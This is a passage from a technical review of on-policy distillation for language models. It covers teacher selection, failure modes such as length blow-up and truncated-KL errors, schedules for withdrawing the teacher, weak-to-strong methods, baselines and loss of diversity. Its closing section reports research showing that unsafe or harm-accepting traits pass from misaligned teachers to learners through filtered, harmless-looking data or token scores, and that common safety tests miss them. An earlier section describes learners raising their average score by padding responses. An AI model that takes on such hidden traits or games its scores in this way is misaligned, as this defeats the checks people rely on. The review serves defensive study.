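R1-Distill-7B gained a lot from AceReason-Nemotron-7B, a model of the same size and family with further reinforcement learning, but little from the higher-scoring R1-Distill-14B. AceReason-Nemotron-7B's corrections were about three times as coherent as R1-Distill-14B's, which supports the cancellation hypothesis. With a 1.5-billion-parameter learner, the two teachers' corrections differed less in coherence at the start, but by step 200 the learner's sensitivity to the same corrections had roughly doubled with AceReason-Nemotron-7B and fallen by 17% with R1-Distill-14B.

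Hong and colleagues also found that the reinforcement-trained teachers' largest corrections fell more often at the openings of sentences and at decisions such as whether to check a step. The larger teachers' largest corrections fell more often inside sentences, on digits and mathematical facts. This suggests what Li and colleagues' second condition may refer to, since models in this family may already know the facts but choose badly when to check their work.

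### When responses grow or shrink

Wang and colleagues saw one learner write longer and longer responses until it hit the length limit, and another end up writing only a few safe opening words. In both cases the average score rose while accuracy fell.

They explain this as a way of raising the average score per token without improving the solution. Suppose a wrong solution has 500 tokens and a total score of −100, an average of −0.20. Adding 2,000 filler tokens that score zero raises the average to −0.04. Stopping right after an opening that restates the problem also keeps the average high, because such openings usually score well.

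This explains the rising average better than it explains the learner's behaviour. In the update Wang and colleagues describe, each token's score changes only that token's probability, so the learner gets no direct reward for diluting an earlier mistake. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) offers another reason for long responses. When a teacher scored responses that had run into a 7,168-token limit, it gave almost no probability at any point to the token that ends the reasoning, so the learner got almost no push to stop.

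Hong and colleagues trace a third route. With JustRL-1.5B as the teacher, R1-Distill-1.5B improved, while Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had never learned to write long solutions, got much worse at MATH within 100 steps. The loss fell in both runs. The teacher's scores pushed the Qwen model away from answering early, and its probability of answering at a set of decision points dropped as follows:

| Model | Probability of answering immediately |
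|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.30 |
| Learner before training | 0.74 |
| Learner at step 20 | 0.19 |
| Learner at step 100 | 0.07 |

At step 20, the learner was right about 30% of the time whether it answered or continued. By step 100, only 8% of its continuations produced an answer, while the teacher was right 60% of the time from the same points. The learner had learned to continue without being able to finish. It then spent most of the run matching the teacher's uncertain probabilities on the learner's own incoherent text. On one fixed batch of that text, the loss fell from 0.79 to 0.06.

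### An error in the loss

Some collapses come from computing reverse KL over only the learner's most probable tokens, the usual way to save memory. *The Many Faces of On-Policy Distillation* shows that this changes the gradient, in which each token's weight is

$$\pi_j\left[\log\frac{\pi_j}{p_j}+1\right].$$

The +1 terms cancel over the whole vocabulary, because the probabilities always add up to 1, but they don't cancel over only the top 20 tokens. Taken by itself, a token's probability then rises only if the teacher gives it more than $e$ (about 2.7) times the learner's probability. If the learner gives a token 0.20 and the teacher gives it 0.30, the bracket is +0.59 and training lowers the token's probability, even though the teacher's is higher.

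In the run the project page describes, training went well at first but deteriorated around step 700. Responses became longer and filled with "wait" and "but". By step 1,000, the model wrote "maybe" almost every time.

Two corrections keep training stable. The program can treat the log-ratio as a fixed weight when it computes the gradient, which removes the +1, or it can rescale both models' probabilities to add up to 1 over the chosen tokens. Li and colleagues used the second method and found that training was smooth with 16 or 64 tokens but unstable with only the learner's top token. Scoring a single sampled token was about as accurate as using 16, because sampling covers the other likely tokens over time.

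The direction of the KL divergence also matters. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) compared forward and reverse KL on text from different sources, using Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Forward KL performed well whichever model wrote the text, while reverse KL was much more sensitive to the source and did better on the learner's own text. Forward KL is therefore worth trying when training with reverse KL is unstable and the teacher's full probabilities are available.

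### Warning signs and tested fixes

| Sign during training | Possible cause | Fix | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the teacher and accuracy both stay flat | Incompatible reasoning, or corrections that cancel | Fine-tune on the teacher's solutions first, or use a related teacher after reinforcement learning | Li and colleagues; Hong and colleagues |
| Loss falls but accuracy stalls or drops | Learner matches the teacher on poor text | More supervised training before distillation | Hong and colleagues |
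| Responses reach the limit or shrink to a few words | Extreme scores, or no signal to stop | Limit the size of each token's score | Wang and colleagues |
| "Wait", "but" and "maybe" multiply | Truncated reverse KL | Correct the loss | *The Many Faces of On-Policy Distillation* |
| Entropy jumps near the end of long responses | Unreliable late scores | Cap responses at 3,000 to 7,000 tokens | Li and colleagues |
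| Entropy falls sharply | Prompts all from the teacher's training set | Mix in other prompts (suggested, not tested) | Li and colleagues |

The supervised stage has the best support. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 200,000 responses from Qwen3-4B, then distilled from the same teacher with about 30,000 other prompts. This learner began distillation with a higher overlap ratio than one that skipped fine-tuning, and it stayed ahead. It had also received far more training, so the comparison doesn't show how much the second stage contributed.

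In a fairer test, Hong and colleagues trained a learner on a teacher's solutions, then either continued that training or switched to on-policy distillation for the same number of steps. Switching gave higher accuracy on AIME problems with anything from one to 32 attempts. Before distillation, a 1.5-billion-parameter learner scored between 45.7% and 47.1% on MATH after anywhere from one to four passes over the supervised data. After 100 steps of distillation, it scored 45.9% with one pass and 56.2% with four. Accuracy at the end of supervised training is therefore a poor test of whether the learner is ready for distillation, though these results come from single runs.

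Li and colleagues' other fix is to choose prompts that suit the teacher. Putting the same problems in the question template used to train JustRL-1.5B raised the learner's accuracy on all three benchmarks. In another pair, problems from the teacher's training set worked better than an equal number of other mathematics problems. The run with the teacher's problems had a *lower* overlap ratio, although the shared tokens held more of the learner's probability, so a low ratio alone is not a reason to stop a run.

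Wang and colleagues tried two ways to limit extreme scores. One clips each score to a fixed range. The other replaces a score $x$ with $\operatorname{sign}(x)\log(1+|x|)$, which turns −10 into −2.4 and leaves small scores almost unchanged. The table gives Qwen3-1.7B-Base's average over seven benchmarks, in percent.

| Teacher | Plain scores | Clipped | Log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B after GRPO | 28.1 | 28.6 | 30.4 |
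| Qwen3-4B after GRPO | 26.7 | 28.1 | 26.8 |

Which fix worked better depended on the teacher, and most of the gains were small. Clipping also made responses shorter with the stronger teacher. With the batch size fixed, one rollout on each of many prompts worked better than two or eight rollouts on fewer prompts, whereas GRPO needs several rollouts per prompt.

A developer can also change the teacher. According to *The Many Faces of On-Policy Distillation*, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO was a better teacher than an unmodified 8-billion-parameter one. The paper recommends fine-tuning the learner first, then training the teacher with verifiable rewards on the same kind of problems, and then distilling with the corrected loss.

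Some of these signs are easy to track. According to the code page for *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, verl, a widely used training library, added the overlap ratio to its logs in May 2026. It also takes little compute, before a full run, to have each candidate teacher score a few hundred of the learner's responses and compare the averages for correct and wrong ones. This comparison is only a rough guide, because Wang and colleagues' best teacher gave the wrong responses higher scores at first, while Li and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter teacher gave the correct ones higher scores and still failed. A very short training run can mislead too, because Wang and colleagues' weaker teachers brought rapid early gains that soon levelled off. The developer therefore has to train with each candidate until such gains level off, then compare the results on held-out problems.

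## Withdrawing the help and checking the result

A learner that copies its teacher's probabilities exactly makes the same mistakes at the same rate. Matching the teacher helps a learner that is far behind, stops helping once it catches up, and makes a learner that starts ahead worse. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026), Feng, Gao and colleagues trained R1-Distill-7B, which scored 56.7% on the 2024 AIME, to match JustRL-1.5B, which scored 51.3%. The learner's score fell to about 50%. JustRL-1.5B also got worse when it learned from the weaker R1-Distill-1.5B, and *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) found that training on shortened responses was enough to cause this decline.

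Adding a reward raises this ceiling but does not remove it. Suppose that at a decisive step the teacher chooses the right token 70% of the time and the learner 90%. Training maximizes the reward, which is 1 for the right token and 0 for the wrong one, minus $\beta$ times the reverse KL divergence from the teacher. The best probability for each token is then proportional to the teacher's probability times $e^{\text{reward}/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, the right token gets a weight of 0.7 × 2.72 = 1.90 against 0.30 for the wrong one, so training lowers the learner's probability of choosing it from 90% to 86%, even though the reward favours it. With $\beta = 0.25$ the probability reaches 99%, but the ceiling disappears only when $\beta$ is zero.

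### Ways to end the help

The simplest way to withdraw the help is to lower the teacher's weight on a fixed schedule. In *STEPS* (2026), the teacher is a copy of the learner that sees extra information. Its weight stays at 0.5 for 10 steps, then falls linearly to zero at step 40. The method holds back the GRPO update on the tokens the teacher guides and restores it at the same pace. After step 40 the teacher no longer runs, which also saves compute. Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization uses a similar decay, and *ATOD* (2026) applies linear schedules to agents that act over many turns. *GIFT* (2026) shrinks the share of tokens that the teacher guides from all to none.

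A schedule fixed in advance may suit one learner and not another. Help given only after failure decreases as the learner improves, but it never ends on problems the learner can't solve. *RELAY* (2026) removes the teacher permanently when the distillation loss is no longer falling quickly.

*RELAY* also has the most direct comparison of the options. Starting from one checkpoint of Qwen3-1.7B, at step 200 of training on medical questions, it removed the teacher, kept it, lowered its weight or refreshed it in separate runs. Removing the teacher gave the highest later scores, even though the teacher still wrote much better answers than the learner. The teacher's scores had therefore stopped helping before the learner caught up. This comparison covers one model in one subject. The stopping rule, tuned on that pair, worked unchanged on three others, but it never triggered with some alternative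 settings.

This result seems to conflict with S2L-PO, where a gradual hand-over beat an abrupt one, but the two methods withdraw different things. In S2L-PO, a small model writes the text, so abruptly removing that model changes everything the learner trains on. *RELAY* removes only scores, and the learner keeps training on its own text.

Once the teacher's help ends, the learner usually trains on rewards alone, and its score at that point is a poor predictor of its final score. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* tested this on Countdown number puzzles. After distillation on three-number problems, small Llama models trained for 300 steps of reinforcement learning on four-number problems. Models distilled with reverse KL at a low learning rate improved quickly and then collapsed. Some of the models with the highest final scores had learned from the teacher's own text with forward KL and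 began reinforcement learning near 0%. Schedules for ending the help are therefore best compared after the reward-only phase.

### Learning the change in the teacher

A weaker teacher can still be useful if the learner copies what training changed in the teacher. Direct On-Policy Distillation, which Feng and colleagues published in July 2026, needs two frozen copies of a small model, one from before reinforcement learning ($\pi_{\text{ref}}$) and one from after it ($\pi_T$). The learner writes the text, and each candidate token $v$ at a position with preceding text $c$ gets the score

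$$r(v) = \log \pi_T(v \mid c) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid c).$$

Here is a made-up example with three possible tokens. The last two columns compare ordinary on-policy distillation with the new score.

| Token | Teacher before | Teacher after | Learner | Score for matching the teacher | Score for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.69 | +0.69 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | +0.22 | −0.18 |
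| C | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | +0.41 | 0 |

Ordinary distillation pushes the learner away from A, because the teacher still uses A less often than the learner does. But the new score pushes the learner towards A, because reinforcement learning doubled how often the teacher uses A.

A KL penalty with weight $\alpha$ keeps the learner near its own starting point. In the ideal case, each token's final probability is proportional to the learner's starting probability times $(\pi_T/\pi_{\text{ref}})^{1/\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 1$, the learner's probabilities become 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, so its probability of A rises to three times the teacher's.

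The score works as a substitute for the reward that trained the teacher. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ has its optimum at $\pi_T \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, so $\log(\pi_T/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equals the reward divided by $\beta$, minus a constant that depends only on the prompt. This equality is exact only if the teacher's training reached that optimum, and real training runs stop short of it.

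Feng and colleagues took R1-Distill-1.5B as the model before training and JustRL-1.5B as the model after it. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | AIME 2024 | After transfer | AIME 2025 | After transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, before and after its own training | 28.5 → 51.3 | – | 24.0 → 37.5 | – |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 | 58.3 | 36.8 | 43.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5 | 77.6 | 65.6 | 68.8 |
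| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7 | 63.1 | 40.5 | 48.8 |

All three learners improved, including the two that were already ahead of the teacher. Feng and colleagues compared response lengths and penalty weights on the same AIME sets, so the gains may be slightly overstated. Training on the first 2,000 tokens of each response gave 48.8%, compared with 45.6% for the first 6,000. Feng and colleagues suggest that late in a long response, the text is unfamiliar to both copies of the teacher, and the difference between them becomes large but unreliable.

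The learner in this method gets no signal about whether its answers are right. On-Policy Reverse Distillation, published in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (Park, Bae and colleagues, September 2026), instead bases its update on the checker's verdicts. It computes the ordinary GRPO push on each token's logit, then makes the part of that push that lies along the teacher's change 50% larger.

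Suppose the learner in the example writes A in a correct answer with an advantage of 1. GRPO pushes the logit of A up by 0.60 and those of B and C down by 0.40 and 0.20. The method changes these pushes to about +0.90, −0.60 and −0.30. If the answer is wrong, the signs reverse, and the method also strengthens the push away from A, but phases this in gradually. The teacher can speed up learning, but it never sets a target for the learner.

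Park and colleagues mostly trained learners that were larger than their teachers, such as an 8-billion-parameter model with a 4-billion-parameter teacher. The scores given below for trained learners are averages over five checkpoints from each run.

| Training | Mathematics | Logic and number puzzles | Code | Visual tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 38.7 | 44.7 | 38.2 | 67.7 |
| Learner, untrained | 26.0 | 5.0 | 27.7 | 54.8 |
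| GRPO | 39.4 | 41.8 | 35.8 | 64.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 39.4 | 42.8 | 38.5 | 65.6 |
| KDRL, weight falling to zero | 44.0 | 44.4 | 36.3 | 64.7 |
| On-Policy Reverse Distillation | 51.9 | 55.2 | 40.1 | 67.5 |

Ordinary distillation stopped near the teacher's level in every column. The new method's average score passed the teacher's in three of the four columns, and its final checkpoint passed the teacher in the fourth. Averaging over checkpoints favors fast learning, so the gaps between methods in the table are larger than they would be after very long training. With a weak teacher that solved only 29% of a set of puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, the learner still reached about 88%.

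When the learner was smaller than its teacher, the method beat ordinary distillation but did not pass the teacher. A 1.7-billion-parameter learner averaged 33.6% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 29.8% for ordinary distillation and 52.3% for its 8-billion-parameter teacher.

The method strengthens the learning signal that GRPO provides, so it fails where GRPO fails. With a weak 1.7-billion-parameter learner, the rollouts in most groups all earned the same reward, which left little signal to strengthen. The method stayed below 20% on the truth-teller puzzles, while ordinary distillation reached 40.5%. Park and colleagues suggest starting such a learner with a brief period of supervised training or distillation.

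A second failure occurred on a puzzle where training had mainly made the teacher's responses shorter. The learner copied this and stalled at 52.5%, below GRPO. Using a "before" copy from step 30, after the teacher's responses had shrunk, raised the result to 89.5%.

### How the baseline changes the gain

Park and colleagues also ran Direct On-Policy Distillation and S2L-PO. Their results for one 8-billion-parameter learner on the 2024 AIME show how much a reported gain depends on the baseline. The learner scored 25.6% before training, 46.6% after GRPO and 60.5% after S2L-PO, so the gain from S2L-PO is 34.9 percentage points over the untrained learner but 13.9 over GRPO.

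| Method | Score | Gain over the untrained learner | Gain over GRPO | Gain over S2L-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct On-Policy Distillation | 35.0 | +9.4 | −11.6 | −25.5 |
| S2L-PO | 60.5 | +34.9 | +13.9 | – |
| On-Policy Reverse Distillation | 66.9 | +41.3 | +20.3 | +6.4 |

Park and colleagues' run of Direct On-Policy Distillation shows a gain of nine points or a loss of twelve, depending on the baseline. In their own tests, Feng and colleagues found that the method beat reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model at equal numbers of steps. Park and colleagues used the settings from that paper without tuning them for their new pair of models. The best penalty weight varies from pair to pair, so the lack of tuning may explain part of the loss. The lead of Park and colleagues' own method also shrinks from 41 points to six as the baseline gets stronger.

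### What a fair comparison needs

The first baseline is plain reinforcement learning with the same compute, including the compute used to train the teacher. Feng and colleagues' headline result is that Qwen3-1.7B rose by ten points in about four hours on eight GPUs, or 32 GPU-hours. They compare this with an earlier project's reinforcement learning run on the same model, which used 32 GPUs for at least a week, or about 5,400 GPU-hours. But their own 1,500-step run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model took about 5,100 GPU-hours, so a developer who had to train such a teacher first would save almost no compute.

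Transfer does save time for larger learners. Training the 7-billion-parameter model directly took about twice as long as training the small one, so the small run plus the transfer takes roughly half as long. Three learners also shared the teacher here, which spreads its training time across them. Park and colleagues give every method equal rollouts and report that theirs adds 11.9% to GRPO's running time, but those figures don't include the GRPO run that produced the teacher. A fair comparison would be with GRPO that spends that compute on extra rollouts or steps for the learner.

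The second baseline is supervised training on the teacher's text, tuned as carefully as the new method. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* distilled a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from 8-billion-parameter teachers on medical, science and arithmetic questions, with three seeds per setting. The best average accuracy was 72% when the learner wrote the training text and 73% when the teacher did. Across settings, scores ranged from 71% to 73% with forward KL but from 35% to 72% with reverse KL, so a comparison that tuned only one method could have reported a very large gain. The responses were only about 100 tokens long. On longer mathematics solutions, training on the learner's own text with reverse KL did best, but that test had only one run per setting.

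Comparing methods takes several seeds because scores vary from run to run. For one of Jang and colleagues' models, the standard deviation between identical GRPO runs was 1.5 points. With that much variation and three runs per method, two averages have to differ by about 3.4 points to pass the usual 5% significance test, and many of the published gains are smaller than that.

Accuracy on one attempt also has to be reported alongside accuracy over many. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, drew 256 answers to each problem from three years of the AIME. Distillation helped a 1.5-billion-parameter learner most on the first attempt, and the gain vanished as the number of attempts grew. For every problem that only the distilled learner had solved, they drew another 768 answers from the untrained learner and read the solutions by hand. After this check,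 no problem remained that only the distilled learner could solve. The untrained learner could solve 73 problems, and the two distilled versions solved 65 and 63 of them. But the distilled versions did not get the extra attempts, so some of the apparent loss may be due to chance.

Finally, the tests should include tasks that the training did not cover. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, the learning rate had the largest effect on such tasks. At the low rate, the average over seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At a rate five times higher, it fell by 11 to 14 points, whichever model wrote the training text. Training on the learner's own text gave an advantage of roughly 10 to 15% on a harder version of Countdown, but this did not reliably last through the later reinforcement learning.

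### Lost variety and new bad habits

Accuracy can rise while a learner becomes much worse to use. Cui and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with Qwen3-4B as the teacher. Accuracy rose from 0.2% to 5.4%, but 99.4% of the learner's responses hit the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive. The teacher's own responses hit the limit 2.1% of the time and were never severely repetitive, so reading them would not have revealed the problem. Before training began, the teacher already gave its best scores to the learner's overlong, repetitive responses. Leaving out responses that hit the limit reduced the problem and raised average accuracy by 3.1 points.

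Variety can shrink even when training succeeds. In the same study, answers to the same problem also became slightly more alike during the successful run. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, learners trained with forward and reverse KL had similar accuracy on one attempt when they wrote most of the text themselves, but the forward-KL learners were significantly more likely to solve a problem at least once in ten attempts (pass@10). Pass@10 is therefore a simple check for lost variety.

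*Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared the coding agent SWE-agent-LM-32B with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the teacher whose work it had trained on. The learner used the teacher's full range of actions, but less evenly. The entropy of its choices was 0.41 bits lower, roughly the difference between choosing among four equally likely options and choosing among three. The reduced variety may not be harmful, since the learner's successful runs were less varied than its failed ones.

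### Traits that pass along with the skill

A learner can also pick up preferences unrelated to the task. Cloud and colleagues called this *subliminal learning* in 2025. In their experiment, a teacher told to love cats continues sequences of three-digit numbers, and a filter removes any output that contains anything but numbers. A learner fine-tuned on the remaining sequences then names cats as its favourite animal more often.

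According to *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), the effect appeared mainly when teacher and learner had the same base model. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it also depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small add-on to the weights. The effect was strongest at intermediate add-on sizes, which differed depending on the animal the teacher preferred, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. A Qwen model trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in 12.9% without it, close to the 8.9% before training. A test for hidden traits should therefore include the training prompt, or it may miss them.

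Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect is fragile, and their evidence for number sequences is good. Ordinary training text seems to produce a much stronger effect. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned teachers on harmful answers to one kind of request, such as medical advice, which made them give harmful answers to other kinds too. Each teacher then taught a copy of the original model on harmless prompts. Where the teacher wrote the text, a filter removed any harmful answers. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the table gives the share of the students' answers after training that were coherent but harmful, averaged over four teachers. The share was 6.7% for the original model and 83.3% for the teachers.

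| Training | General prompts | MATH prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on the teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Distillation on the teacher's answers, with its full probabilities | 71.5% | 31.8% |

With general prompts, scoring the learner's own text passed the trait on more strongly than supervised training did. In a test on another model, the trait spread just as much when the researchers removed the learner's harmful answers before each update. Training on MATH prompts passed on much less of the trait, even with six times as many prompts. All these learners started as copies of the teacher's original model and were trained with LoRA, the conditions under which Nief and colleagues found the effect strongest.

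A student can pick up a teacher's traits even when the two models do not share an origin. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained one version of Qwen3-32B to accept a risk of harm to people in order to reach a goal and another to refuse it. Both then answered the same science questions, and the researchers kept only correct answers, none of which involved harmful requests. Granite-4.1-8B, a model from another family, avoided harm in 51.5% of test scenarios after learning from the cautious teacher and in 28.1% after learning from the other. Learning from token scores alone gave a smaller gap, 42.5% against 33.4%. With Mistral teachers the effect was weaker, and Granite showed almost none of it.

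About 2% of the tokens carried much of the trait. At these positions, the two teachers would have chosen different next tokens, often ordinary words. Leaving these tokens out of training cut Granite's gap from 23.5 points to 9.5, but leaving out the same number of random tokens did not reduce it.

The trait can pass to the learner even through a single score per answer. In Kim and Choi (2026), *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, a judge with a hidden preference for one animal scored lists of invented syllables or numbers, and the learner trained on those scores with GRPO. The learner's preference moved towards the judge's animal in 17 of 46 valid settings, at a 5% false-discovery rate. The shifts were small, typically around a 7% change in the relative likelihood of two animal names, and Kim and Choi detected none when the judge came from a different model family. A program that checks final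 answers has no such preferences, which is another reason to end training with plain reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards.

*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* found a different pattern for style. When the teacher was instructed to reason in Spanish, learners switched to Spanish almost completely, except those that wrote their own text and trained with reverse KL. A Spanish word is very unlikely in the middle of a learner's English sentence, so reverse KL barely raises its probability. Careless advice uses words that are already likely for the learner, which may be why on-policy training did not block it.

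Common safety tests can miss these changes. Tang and Yen's learners did not differ consistently on two benchmarks of refusing harmful requests, and the gap appeared only when they had to make a choice in a scenario. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that related traits can rise too, so testing only for the teacher's known trait is too narrow. The most informative check is to train a second learner on the same questions with a different teacher and compare how the two learners behave outside the training task. Any consistent difference must come from the teachers, since fine-tuning affects both learners.

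Ending the teacher's help does not undo what the learner has already picked up. When Tang and Yen followed distillation with preference training for safety, the learner distilled from the harm-accepting teacher improved but still avoided harm less often than one distilled from the original teacher. Supervised safety training made harm avoidance worse. Askin and colleagues had better results with a well-behaved teacher, which brought harmful learners back close to their original level whether it supplied text or only scores.
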